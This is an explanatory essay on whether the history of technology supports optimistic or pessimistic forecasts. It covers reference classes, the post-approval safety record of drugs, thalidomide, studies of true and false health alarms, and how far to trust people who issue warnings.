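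A turkey that has been fed every day expects to be fed on Thanksgiving too. Another hundred days of meals would not correct its mistake, because it doesn't know why it is being fed. The butcher feeds it because he intends to kill it, so the reason for the meals also guarantees that they will end. The turkey could have avoided the mistake if it had known the butcher's plans. It could also have predicted its death by ordinary induction if it had looked at what happened to earlier turkeys on the farm instead of at the days of its own life.

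With some technologies, past success makes later problems more likely. A course of antibiotics kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply, so successful treatment makes later treatment less effective. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in 1945. In some forests, putting out every small fire lets dead wood build up, so each year without a fire adds fuel for a larger one.

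Most good records, as far as anyone knows, have no underlying cause that will eventually end them. People have worn spectacles for about seven centuries, and nothing about spectacles suggests that a disaster is building up. Someone who compares an optimist to a turkey that is fed every day until it is slaughtered still has to identify what would end the good record. A bad record may also bring about its own end, as when an epidemic leaves so many survivors immune that it dies out.

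### Is "technology" more like bismuth or wax?

By Norton's standard, "technology", like "wax", seems too varied a category to support a general prediction. Burton made much the same complaint about Andreessen's list of successes. We can infer almost nothing about what something does to lungs, rivers or the climate from the fact that people made it for a purpose.

Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* raises this objection to *Pessimists Archive*, a podcast about past fears of inventions such as the telephone, the bicycle and the novel. The podcast's producers ask why people can't trust their own history. The article replies that the success of the early motor car is not evidence about the personal data that a driverless car may collect, or about the security risks of connecting cars to a network. This is a good reply, but the article then argues for scepticism towards new ideas because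 90 per cent of startups fail, as do 95 per cent of the 30,000 consumer products that companies launch each year. That argument also relies on a very broad class, and commercial failure has little to do with harm; leaded petrol, one of the article's own examples of a harmful invention, sold extremely well.

*Against 'instantaneous' expertise* argues that extraordinary claims about prospective technologies often have no relevant past cases to compare them with. On this view, past experience may suggest a hypothesis about a new device but is not evidence that the hypothesis is true. This seems too strict when the device has familiar parts. For example, experience with existing petrol engines is evidence that a new kind of petrol engine will emit carbon dioxide.

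A mixed class is not useless either. Drivers differ enormously, yet an insurer can predict next year's claims quite well from last year's, because next year's drivers will be much the same mixture. "Technology" could support a prediction in the same way, provided that the mixture stays the same. Suppose that nine in ten new technologies belong to a kind with a 2 per cent chance of a serious side effect, and one in ten to a kind with a 40 per cent chance. The overall rate is then

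0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%

If the risky kind grows to half of all new technologies, the overall rate rises to 21 per cent, even though neither kind has become more dangerous. A forecaster who missed the change and relied on the historical average would underestimate the rate. Even if the mixture stays constant, 5.8 per cent is a poor estimate for any particular technology, because its true rate is either 2 or 40 per cent.

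### One chemical in four classes

The difficulty of choosing a class for a new pesticide is an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree* traces the problem to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, who pointed out that every thing or event has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes.

Suppose a company wants to sell a new synthetic chemical that waterproofs jackets and takes decades to break down. A forecaster could count it as a technology, a consumer product, a synthetic chemical or a persistent synthetic chemical. The figures below are invented to show how much the prediction can change depending on the category.

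| Reference class | Past cases | Cases with a serious side effect | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| Consumer products | 4,000 | 40 | 1% |
| Synthetic chemicals in wide use | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Persistent synthetic chemicals in wide use | 50 | 30 | 60% |

All four rows are true of the same imaginary history. The company could say that products like this one are safe 99 times in 100, and a critic could say that they usually do serious harm, both using accurate numbers.

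Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, advised forecasters to use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. Here that favours the persistent chemicals. But a class can be narrowed in many ways, and each leaves fewer cases. If only three of the fifty persistent chemicals dissolve in water and build up in blood, as the new one does, their record is more relevant than that of the fifty but much less reliable. Reichenbach's rule gives no method for weighing relevance against reliability. Alan Hájek has argued that the problem of choosing a class affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He concludes that probabilities are always relative to a class or condition, so the chemical has no single chance of doing harm that we could find by choosing the right class.

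That doesn't make every class equally good for forecasting. Persistence is worth singling out because it affects how much of the chemical accumulates. If people release E tonnes a year of a substance with a half-life of h years, the amount in the environment levels off at

E × h / ln 2

where ln 2 is about 0.69. For releases of 1,000 tonnes a year and a half-life of ten days, this comes to about 40 tonnes. With a half-life of fifty years it comes to about 72,000 tonnes. The persistent substance takes fifty years to reach even half of that level, so any harm that depends on the total may appear long after the product has become popular. If everyone then stops using it, half of what has built up will still be there fifty years later. Persistence therefore makes a harm both larger and harder to reverse, which are two of the ways in which a side effect can be serious. Being a consumer product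 has no comparable effect.

Glass lasts for a very long time and does little damage, so persistence alone doesn't make a substance harmful. The forecaster also has to know what the chemical does while it lasts, because "persistent chemical" is only a rough category for cases that share part of a mechanism.

The forecaster must also check that the members of the reference class were not chosen for the outcome being predicted. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent organic pollutants, lists chemicals partly because there is evidence that they harm people or the environment. A forecaster who used that list as the reference class would find that every member is harmful, but would learn nothing about how likely a persistent chemical not yet on the list is to be harmful.

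Freon, a refrigerant that companies introduced around 1930, shows that the wrong comparison class can look reasonable. Compared with other refrigerants, it was an obvious improvement, because it was neither toxic nor flammable and the gases it replaced had poisoned people when refrigerators leaked. But the stability that made Freon safe in a kitchen also let it drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight broke it down and released chlorine that destroyed ozone.

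Forecasters can look for properties like this before they know how people will use a technology. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* applies such a method to gene drives, genetic elements that pass to more offspring than usual and can therefore spread through a wild population. The method assesses how deep and how intense a technology's intervention is, on the hypothesis that the character of a technology largely determines how much remains unknown about its hazards. Classing technologies this way is more promising than classing them as "technology" or "consumer product", though someone still has to show that the deeper interventions did more harm.

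### Comparing mechanisms

Even the best class doesn't show how a particular member will behave. Toxicologists usually test a new chemical on animals and then infer what it would do to people. In his book *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a circularity in such inferences. To know that rats are a good model for people, toxicologists need to know how the chemical works in people, but if they already knew that, they would not need to test it on rats.

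Steel's solution is to compare the mechanism at a few chosen stages, a method he calls comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out how the chemical leads to the disease in animals. They then compare animals and people only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the result. If every earlier stage affects the disease through one intermediate product, they may be able to compare that product and ignore the earlier stages.

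One of his examples is aflatoxin B1, a poison from a mould that grows on nuts and grain. It gives rats liver cancer at low doses, but mice are highly resistant. Counting species would have given researchers one result on each side. The liver turns aflatoxin into a reactive compound that damages DNA, and mice have an enzyme that neutralises this compound very efficiently. Human livers neutralise it much less efficiently, so in this respect people resemble rats. Researchers could learn this from liver tissue without exposing anyone to aflatoxin.

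The method is less helpful for predicting how large an effect will be. Khosrowi argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that economists run into the same circle when they use the results of a policy trial to predict the policy's effect on a different population, because their methods require so much information about the new population that they could work out the effect from that information alone. Toxicologists likewise need far more knowledge to predict how many people will get cancer from a chemical than to say that the chemical probably causes cancer in people.

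Forecasters can use Steel's approach to compare technologies as well as species. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced Freon and similar gases in many refrigerators, contain no chlorine, so chemists could correctly predict that they would do almost no damage to the ozone layer. A tally of past refrigerants would have supported this prediction much less well. But many hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases. Forecasters who compare mechanisms learn only about the harms they think to check for, and a new technology may also do harm in a way that none of its predecessors did. The X-1 was an easier case in this respect, because its designers already knew which failures to prevent.

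### Revolutionary benefits and familiar risks

When several reference classes are available, people may choose the one that supports the conclusion they want. Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, finds this pattern among nanotechnology enthusiasts, who call the technology a revolution when they describe its benefits. Documents behind the United States government's nanotechnology programme predicted that the technology's effect in the new century would at least equal that of antibiotics, integrated circuits and man-made polymers combined. Drexler compared the coming changes to the industrial revolution, antibiotics and nuclear weapons all at once.

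When people express fear of nanotechnology, its defenders describe it as familiar. Sparrow quotes a researcher who points out that car tyres are black because they contain trillions of nanoscale carbon particles. A textbook cites a fourth-century Roman cup whose glass contains tiny particles of silver and gold. Others observe that living cells have been doing nanotechnology for billions of years.

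Some advocates also argue that people already breathe nanoparticles from diesel exhaust, forest fires and sea air, so engineered ones should be less worrying. Sparrow replies that even if these familiar particles are the right reference class, their record is bad, since some of them are known to kill thousands of people a year in cities. Sparrow also rejects the reference class because engineered particles differ from accidental ones in a way that could affect the harm. Accidental particles vary widely in size and shape, whereas engineered ones are uniform and have particular structures, so they may well behave differently.

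Sparrow's evidence is a collection of quotations, so it can't show how common the inconsistency is. He says that most contributors to the debate use only one of the two descriptions, so the contradiction is often between different advocates. He also notes that critics of nanotechnology do roughly the reverse and tend to stress its novelty when they want to arouse fear. A technology could also be revolutionary in one respect and familiar in another. A new battery, for example, might transform transport and still pose only the ordinary risks of a well-known metal. Anyone who claims both things about a technology has to argue for each separately.

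Some evidence suggests that experts keep the two judgements apart. *Scientists versus Regulators*, a survey about engineered nanomaterials, found that experts who saw the risks as new and uncertain tended to rate them as higher (a correlation of 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match). Seeing the benefits as novel had practically no connection with perceived risk (−0.01). If enthusiasm about new benefits made experts play down the risks, the second correlation should have been clearly negative. However, experts answering a questionnaire have less reason to be selective than someone asking for research funds.

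### The pessimistic induction about science

Philosophers of science have spent decades debating an argument that closely resembles the pessimistic induction about technology. Its best-known source is a 1981 paper by Larry Laudan.

1. Many past scientific theories were successful for a time and turned out to be false.
2. Present theories are successful in much the same way.
3. Therefore present theories are probably false too.

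The discarded theories include the ideas that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, that heat is a fluid, and that light travels through an invisible ether.

Defenders of present theories mostly reply that these theories differ from the discarded ones in relevant ways. Scientists have tested them more severely, and the best of them correctly predicted phenomena that nobody had yet observed. Some add that much of the old theories survived. Physicists still use Augustin Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light, for example, although they have abandoned the ether he believed in. Others object that the list of failed theories is hand-picked, as lists of harmful inventions usually are.

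Better testing alone does not show that today's theories will last. In 1880, Newton's theory of gravity was far better tested than anything before it and had led astronomers to Neptune, yet Einstein replaced it within forty years. A difference between past and present theories is a reason to expect a different outcome only if it removes whatever made the earlier theories fail. Kyle Stanford has argued that they failed because scientists repeatedly did not think of the alternatives that later replaced them. If he is right, testing current theories more severely won't solve the problem unless scientists have also become better at imagining alternatives.

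The same standard applies to claims that technologies are safer now. Regulators in many countries require toxicity tests that companies did not have to run a century ago, which matters for poisons but much less for harms that nobody thinks to test for. One can check such a claim by asking whether the same reasoning would have worked in the past. A refrigerator company in 1930 could have said truthfully that it had replaced poisonous gases with one that had passed safety tests, but that gas went on to damage the ozone layer.

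The parallel between false theories and harmful technologies is imperfect. A false theory can still be extremely useful. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics, for example, because its errors are tiny at everyday speeds. So the failure of a theory often does its users very little harm. But by the time people discover that a widely used technology is harmful, it has usually done some damage.

### Disbelief in a uniform future

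Hume concluded that we have no reason to believe the future will resemble the past. Ćirković and Walker (2021), in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, go further and argue that we have reason to believe it won't. They borrow Laudan's term "pessimistic meta-induction" for their argument but use it in a different sense.

1. As technology advances, intentional action affects, or could affect, more and more of the universe.
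2. The parts of the universe that intelligent behaviour can affect are less predictable than the rest.
3. Therefore our ability to predict the course of the universe will diminish.

Ćirković and Walker's main example is Halley's Comet. In 1945 astronomers correctly predicted that it would make its closest approach to the Sun in February 1986. Astronomers now predict the next approach for 28 July 2061. In 2020 that date was 41 years away, as 1986 was in 1945, and the instruments and calculations have improved. Yet Ćirković and Walker think the 2061 forecast deserves less confidence, because by then many countries and companies may be able to knock the comet off course. They imagine a Society for Thwarting Astronomical Predictions that sends a rocket to do it.

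A comparison of the sciences supports the second premise. Astronomers can predict comets decades ahead, but nobody can say who will lead a government in 2061. In climate science, outcomes reportedly vary more between scenarios of how society will develop than between physical models of the climate. The first premise explicitly covers unintended effects such as global warming, so if the argument works, side effects would reach more of the world and become harder to forecast.

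The second premise is the weak one, because people often use technology to make things more predictable. Heating keeps a house near 20°C while the temperature outside varies, and a dam can even out the flow of a river. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for the Earth, the ability to deflect it would make the planet's future more predictable. Ćirković and Walker say that explaining why the social world is less predictable is beyond their scope, and that their argument needs only the observation that it is. But by Norton's standard they need the explanation. Without it, they can't tell whether a comet's path will become more or less predictable once people are able to move it.

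The premise also conflates what people could affect with what they will affect. The ability to divert Halley's Comet lowers confidence in the forecast only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. Proponents of the premise admit that this is not particularly likely, so the forecast for 2061 remains very good.

Ćirković and Walker deal better with the charge that they refute themselves by predicting that predictions will fail. They claim only that forecasts will get worse on the whole, and a weather forecaster could say that about weather forecasts without contradiction. But their argument relies on some regularities continuing, such as the growth of technology and the unpredictability of people. So they reject only the idea that the universe stays uniform in all respects, including human activity. Few people who argue from the history of technology need to assume that much. A chemist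 who predicts that a persistent chemical will accumulate assumes that its chemistry will stay the same and that people will keep releasing it. Ćirković and Walker's doubts apply only to the assumption about people, since the chemistry is about as secure as anything in science.

Even if Ćirković and Walker are right that the future will be less predictable, it will not necessarily be more harmful. They recall the nineteenth-century worry that growing cities would fill up with horse manure. Engines removed that problem but caused others, such as air pollution, so a forecaster could have been too pessimistic about the streets or too optimistic about the air. Ćirković and Walker recommend preparing for a range of risks, as an investor spreads money over different assets. This is sensible, but ordinary uncertainty about forecasts is enough to justify it.

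## What the record of harms and false alarms shows

Hardly anyone has systematically counted the side effects of technologies. Medicines are the main exception, because regulators keep lists of the drugs they approve and of problems found later. Outside medicine, researchers have mostly counted warnings or collected cases of a single kind.

### New medicines

The best-known count covers all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the drugs until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* (2017) reports that 32.0 per cent of them, or about 71, had at least one safety event. The 123 events were three withdrawals from the market for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings (the strongest warning on an American drug label) and 59 safety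 communications, which are public notices about a risk.

A study of 222 drugs can support either optimism or pessimism, because only three (1.4 per cent) had to leave the market but nearly a third turned out to have a safety problem that the label had not dealt with. A boxed warning usually marks a serious side effect, since the FDA reserves it for risks such as death or severe injury. Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval* reports that 61 drugs received one. But the study's abstract, in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, counts warnings rather than drugs, and one drug can receive several. Counting the three withdrawals, at most 64 drugs (29 per cent) had a boxed warning or were withdrawn, and the true number is probably lower.

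These risks came to light late because the trials before approval are small and short. According to The Hospitalist, most of the main trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Suppose a side effect strikes one patient in 5,000. The chance that a trial of 1,000 patients sees even one case is

1 − (4,999/5,000)^1,000 ≈ 18%

If a drug harms one in 5,000 people and a million take it, about 200 will be harmed. Downing said that new risks emerged four years after approval on average.

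More recent counts cover narrower groups of drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on provisional evidence of benefit. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers medicines for rare diseases.

| Study | Drugs | Follow-up | Any safety action | Serious action | Withdrawn for safety |
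|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 222 new drugs, 2001–2010 | median 11.7 years | 32.0% | at most 29% | 3 |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs, 2011–2020 | at least 4 years | 69.2% | 11.5% with a new boxed warning | 2 |
| *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* | about 214 drugs for rare diseases, 1999–2018 | median 6.7 years | 69.2% | 14.5% | 0 |

The two later studies in the table also counted ordinary additions to the label, which Downing's team left out, so the higher figures in the fourth column don't show that drugs have become twice as dangerous. By Downing's definition, at most 12 of the 52 cancer drugs (23 per cent) had an event. Even that comparison is rough, because the cancer drugs had been on sale for less time. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older estimate that a new drug has a 20 per cent chance of getting a new boxed warning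 or being withdrawn within 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings came after the first seven years, too late for many studies to include.

The results also depend on how hard people look for harm. The FDA had told the makers of 13 of the cancer drugs to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies, and 12 of those drugs later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have chosen drugs it was already worried about, but Mooghali and colleagues think that active monitoring helps to find harm. If so, a technology that nobody monitors will seem safer than it is.

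All these studies count surprises, so they omit side effects that the label described from the start, such as the nausea of chemotherapy. Twelve of the 52 cancer drugs carried a boxed warning at approval, and six received a new one later. The counts also leave out every drug that failed its trials. They are therefore a good reference class for the next medicine to win approval, but a poor one for a new plastic or social network, which may reach millions of people without any trial.

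### Thalidomide

Testing missed thalidomide's worst side effect, birth defects, because the tests did not check for it. The West German company Grünenthal began selling the drug without prescription in October 1957 and advertised it as exceptionally safe. Laboratory rodents survived enormous doses. Grünenthal had not established the drug's effects in pregnancy, and a study of pregnant rats or mice might have found little, because their embryos are much less sensitive to it than human ones. Late in 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to shortened or missing limbs in newborns, and Grünenthal withdrew it. By then it had gone on sale in more than 40 countries.

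The United States was not one of them. An American company had applied for approval in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more. When reports from Britain linked long-term use to nerve damage, she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company had still not satisfied her when the news arrived from Germany, but it had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, and at least 17 American children were born with the deformities. West Germany, with less than a third of the American population, had several thousand.

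No American test found the danger of thalidomide, although people often describe the episode as a triumph of careful testing. Kelsey's questions delayed the drug while families in other countries discovered what it did. Waiting helps a country only if another country adopts the technology first or someone uses the time to run a better test.

Waiting also harms people, but its victims are harder to identify. The mother of a child with malformed limbs remembers the tablets she took, but when a patient dies of a heart attack two years before a useful drug is approved, the family has no reason to blame the regulator. Yudkowsky cites an estimate of the casualties from slow drug approval, but such figures depend heavily on guesses about which drugs would have arrived sooner and how well they would have worked.

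Faster approval also reduces safety, and the evidence for that is more direct. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that drugs that went through accelerated pathways were 3.5 times as likely to receive a boxed warning after approval. Some of this difference is probably due to the drugs themselves, since the faster route is meant for dangerous diseases, and doctors accept harsher treatments for those. The studies in the table count only harms, so they can't show whether getting these drugs early helped patients more than it hurt them. Thalidomide itself is now used again, under strict rules against taking it in pregnancy, to treat a complication of leprosy and a bone marrow cancer.

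### Warnings that came too late

Outside medicine, there is no list of approved technologies from which to calculate the share that caused harm. The most ambitious collection of harms is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume, published in 2001, contained 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. They included asbestos, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and mad cow disease. The second volume (2013) has 20 more, according to IISD (2013), a research institute on sustainable development. These include leaded petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan.

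In all the cases in the first volume, and most in the second, someone noticed a danger early and governments acted late or not at all. The editors chose the cases for that reason, so the cases prove that this happens and help to explain why, but they can't show how often.

The editors knew that critics would ask about government precautions that proved unnecessary. For the first volume, they invited industry representatives to submit examples, but no suitable ones emerged. The second volume included a study of the question, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

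### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for regulations that somebody had called an overreaction, interviewed experts, and identified 88 cases. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. They relied first on international scientific reviews, then on national ones, and on individual papers only where there were no reviews. Their table sorts the cases as follows.

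| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| The critics ignored other risks of the same thing | 7 |
| The remedy would have traded one risk for another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four were saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu and a disease of maize called southern corn leaf blight. Only the first two were alarms about a technology. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it gave rats bladder cancer. Researchers later found that the mechanism that causes cancer in rats appears not to operate in people. With aflatoxin, by contrast, people did resemble the vulnerable rat. The FDA had allowed irradiation of canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, when animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. In 1981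 a World Health Organization review found irradiated food safe to eat, and in 1983 the FDA began to allow new uses, starting with spices and seasonings.

The swine flu case is unusual because the alarm was about a virus and the side effect came from the response to it. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain resembling that of 1918, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when doctors noticed a rare paralysing illness, Guillain-Barré syndrome, in roughly one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000, compared with fewer than one in a million among the unvaccinated. The government suspended the programme, and the epidemic never came. The response to a false alarm had caused deaths, although the experts who voted for vaccination had thought there was little to lose.

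Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". They count four false alarms in 88 cases (5 per cent), but this conclusion is less well supported than the count suggests, because the share of false alarms depends on how one treats the other categories. If we keep only the cases in which regulators acted and the verdict is simply "real" or "false", the share is 4 in 32 (12.5 per cent). Adding the 11 alarms on which no regulator acted, and assuming all were false, raises it to 15 in 43 (35 per cent). If every uncertain case were also false, it would be 47 in 75 (63 per cent). The last two figures are upper limits, since one of the unregulated alarms concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure many women.

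Some of the uncertain cases have since become clearer. Hansen and Tickner classed a possible link between mobile phones and cancer as uncertain, partly because few people had used a phone for more than ten years. In 2024 a review for the World Health Organization found that phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of the precautionary principle, attacked the study in an article on Cambridge Network. It objected that "high confidence" is Hansen and Tickner's own judgement, that the study counts an environmental campaign as a false alarm only if a regulator gives in to it, and that the study treats the risks of genetically modified crops as an open question. The Alliance wrongly says that Hansen and Tickner filed the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella under uncertain evidence. They filed it under alarms without regulation, and they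 agree that large studies found no link with autism.

The group's point still holds despite the mistake. Parents who believed the autism story left their children unvaccinated, and some of those children caught dangerous diseases, even though no regulator had acted. Hansen and Tickner were testing whether the precautionary principle leads to excessive regulation, and their definition is reasonable for that purpose. But it is too narrow for measuring how often fears about technology are false, or how much harm the false ones do.

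They also claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers. The study doesn't support this, because the two groups come from separate searches. An editorial team looking for instructive examples chose the missed dangers, while the false alarms had to pass a strict test. A fair comparison would start with one list of warnings and track how each one turned out.

Hansen and Tickner's result is much more damaging to the critics of regulation. The 88 cases were supposed to be overreactions, and many came from a few books that collected groundless fears, evidently without checking very carefully that they were groundless. One was the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Hansen and Tickner cite it for 28 of their cases, and judged only two of those to be false alarms and six to be real risks.

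### Following one list of warnings

The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to a fair comparison. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a Resources for the Future review of his book, explains that he took 31 health warnings about technology from an earlier study of American public controversies between 1948 and 1971 and examined how they looked a generation later. They included warnings about asbestos, DDT, oral contraceptives, X-rays and thalidomide, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken.

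That makes 58 per cent of the alarms true, so in this sample they were neither usually hysterical nor nearly always right. The sample was small and not random. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 41 to 74 per cent. Edward Lawless, who assembled the original cases, chose 45 from more than 200 without closely following fixed criteria. He also left out transport accidents and most dangers at work, two areas with much undisputed harm.

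Experts also disagree about which alarms were false. Seven of the alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner reviewed came from Mazur's book, and they accepted none of the seven as false. They classed two, mercury in fish and the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate, as real risks. In 1959 Americans stopped buying cranberries because of traces of a weedkiller suspected of causing cancer. The review of Mazur's book calls this a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner say the evidence is still uncertain. Much of the disagreement is about how sure one must be that something is harmless before calling an alarm false.

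Mazur also found that warnings that began as ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from government agents or citizens' groups. Warnings were also true more often when they appeared at a quiet time than when the news was already full of health scares. Heavily promoted warnings were as likely to be true as routine ones. The most famous exception to the first two patterns is Rachel Carson, a writer with no post at a scientific institution, who attacked DDT when people still remembered the alarms over cranberries and thalidomide.

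### Bicycles, railways and coffee

Popular collections of old fears are less systematic. In *There's More to Technophobia Than the Fear of Technology*, Walter recalls that in the 1890s some people blamed the bicycle for insanity, especially in women. Physicians wrote of "bicycle face", a weary look with dark shadows under the eyes. A list from the humour site Cracked adds "railway spine" and the fear that sewing machines would harm the soul. These collections are meant to make readers laugh and then wonder whether today's worries will look as silly.

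Several of the standard examples of false alarms are less silly than they look. Victorian doctors diagnosed "railway spine" in people who had been in train crashes and had pain, tremors or bad dreams but no visible injury. They were wrong to blame the spine, but the crashes were real, and a doctor today might well diagnose psychological trauma. People who feared electricity in the 1880s had seen it kill, and their fear helped make it safer. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in the wires above a Manhattan street, in front of a large crowd, and New York began to cut down the overhead wires.

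Coffee has prompted at least two alarms. Hansen and Tickner list a suspected link with pancreatic cancer among the alarms that nobody acted on. The older and better-known alarm came from kings, who thought that coffee houses bred sedition. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander points out in a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten that the kings had reason to worry, since people who met in coffee houses helped to organise the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. Whether that counts as a harmful side effect of coffee depends on one's view of monarchy.

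### What one false alarm proves

Alexander's essay criticizes people who argue that because coffee was feared and turned out well, we needn't worry about artificial intelligence. He compares this to arguing that because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, artificial intelligence must be a fish. His objection applies to any technology that people expect to turn out well because one earlier fear was mistaken.

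Alexander then tries a better version of the argument, in which the example may be meant to remind the listener of many others, such as the panics over marijuana and violent video games. But the listener can just as easily remember dangers that people ignored for too long, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. To use the first list as a rule of thumb, one would have to show that panics are more common than complacency. Alexander thinks the difficulty of showing this is somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle". He finds the same fault in an argument from his own side. People who worry about artificial intelligence like to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but this proves only that experts have been wrong at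 least once.

An example chosen because it was a false alarm is weak evidence of how often warnings are false. Suppose that either 90 per cent of past warnings were false or only 10 per cent were. With thousands to search through, someone looking for a false one would find it in either case, so finding it barely helps us decide between the two hypotheses. A warning drawn at random would be much more informative. If it were false, the evidence would favour the first hypothesis by nine to one, because the chance of drawing a false warning is 90 per cent on the first and 10 per cent on the second.

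Alexander accepts that an unbiased survey would be some evidence, but he doubts that one more data point would add much when we know so much else about what is dangerous. This seems right about a single case but less convincing about a large survey, which is where the best reply to him starts.

### How far to trust people who warn

If someone followed several hundred warnings, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and nearly all were false, it would be unreasonable to ignore that record when judging the next one. We judge weather forecasters and stock-pickers by their records. This argument is strongest when the failed warnings came from the same people as the new one, or rested on the same kind of reasoning. For example, a man who has predicted five famines that never came deserves less attention when he predicts a sixth. Mazur's findings suggest that sources do differ in reliability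 and that we can measure the differences.

A broad record of failed warnings is evidence, but it is easy to draw too much from it, because critics can be wrong most of the time and still be worth listening to. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new technologies, 50 will do serious harm. Critics warn against 40 of the harmful ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so about 70 per cent of their warnings (95 of 135) are false. Yet a technology they warned against has about a 30 per cent chance of doing serious harm, six times the average of 5 per cent. The chance for a technology they did not warn against is about 1 per cent (10 in 865).

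Suppose that 5 per cent of technologies do serious harm, and that critics warn against 80 per cent of all technologies, whether harmful or not. Then 95 per cent of their warnings are false, but a technology they warn against still has the same 5 per cent chance of doing serious harm as any other. Their warnings are useless and should be ignored, not treated as a sign of safety. A warning would lower the chance of harm only if critics were more likely to warn against a harmless technology than a harmful one.

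This limits how much the history of false fears can support the optimistic induction. At most, that history can cancel the extra worry that a warning would otherwise cause, which leaves the forecaster with the base rate for technologies of that kind. The base rate includes harms that nobody warned about. In ConnectSafely's *They Built What?!*, an early writer on internet safety admits that his 1994 guide for families concentrated on risks that proved rare and left out others that proved more important. None of his early work mentioned cyberbullying. A critic who checked only the dangers in his guide would have concluded that the internet was safer than people feared.

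How reliable a person's warnings have been also matters less when other people can check the reasons for them. People could see that Merrell, the American applicant, had sent Kelsey no good evidence about the drug's safety in pregnancy without knowing how often she had been right before.

### Gaps in the record

Researchers can't say what share of technologies have serious side effects because there is no agreed list of technologies. The car could be one entry, or the engine, tyre and fuel additive could each have their own. Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases include both pesticides in general and DDT in particular. Second-hand smoke appears three times, as a real risk for lung cancer, an uncertain one for hearing loss, and in a separate entry for breast cancer. Anyone counting can raise or lower the share by splitting harmful technologies more or less finely than harmless ones.

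The technologies on the list would also need equal periods of follow-up. Otherwise, recent ones will tend to look safer than old ones because their harms have had less time to appear. Downing's team could follow each drug for about a decade, and by the older estimate many boxed warnings take longer than that to be issued. Freon had been on the market for more than forty years before chemists suspected that it was destroying ozone.

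Harm that a warning prevented is the hardest to measure. In the 1970s American scientists found that nitrites, which keep bacon and ham free of the bacteria that cause botulism, can form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines. The government let producers keep using nitrites, but from 1978 it made them use less and add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound to block the reaction. Within a year of the first inspections, almost all bacon was free of detectable nitrosamines. The American Council on Science and Health included nitrites in its collection of unfounded scares. If the reform prevented some cancers, their absence now makes the warning look foolish. People still have the same argument about the "millennium bug", a fault in the way computers stored dates. Companies and governments spent huge sums on repairs before 1 January 2000, and very little went wrong.

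Researchers can sometimes estimate an averted harm by comparing places that acted with places that did not. Thalidomide allows an unusually clear comparison. If the drug had harmed American children at the West German rate, roughly 10,000 would have been harmed instead of 17 or a few more. The estimate is rough because American doctors might have prescribed the drug less freely than West German chemists sold it. For most technologies even a rough estimate is impossible, because all rich countries receive the warning and take precautions within a few years of each other, leaving no group without precautions for comparison.

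## Calculating from the record: common harms and catastrophes

If somebody did compile a proper list of technologies and their harms, a forecaster would still need a way to get from the list to a prediction. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied one in 1774, the rule of succession. If an outcome occurred in s of n past trials, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

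The rule gives sensible estimates for harms that have happened often. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the estimate depends mostly on what the forecaster assumed before looking at the record.

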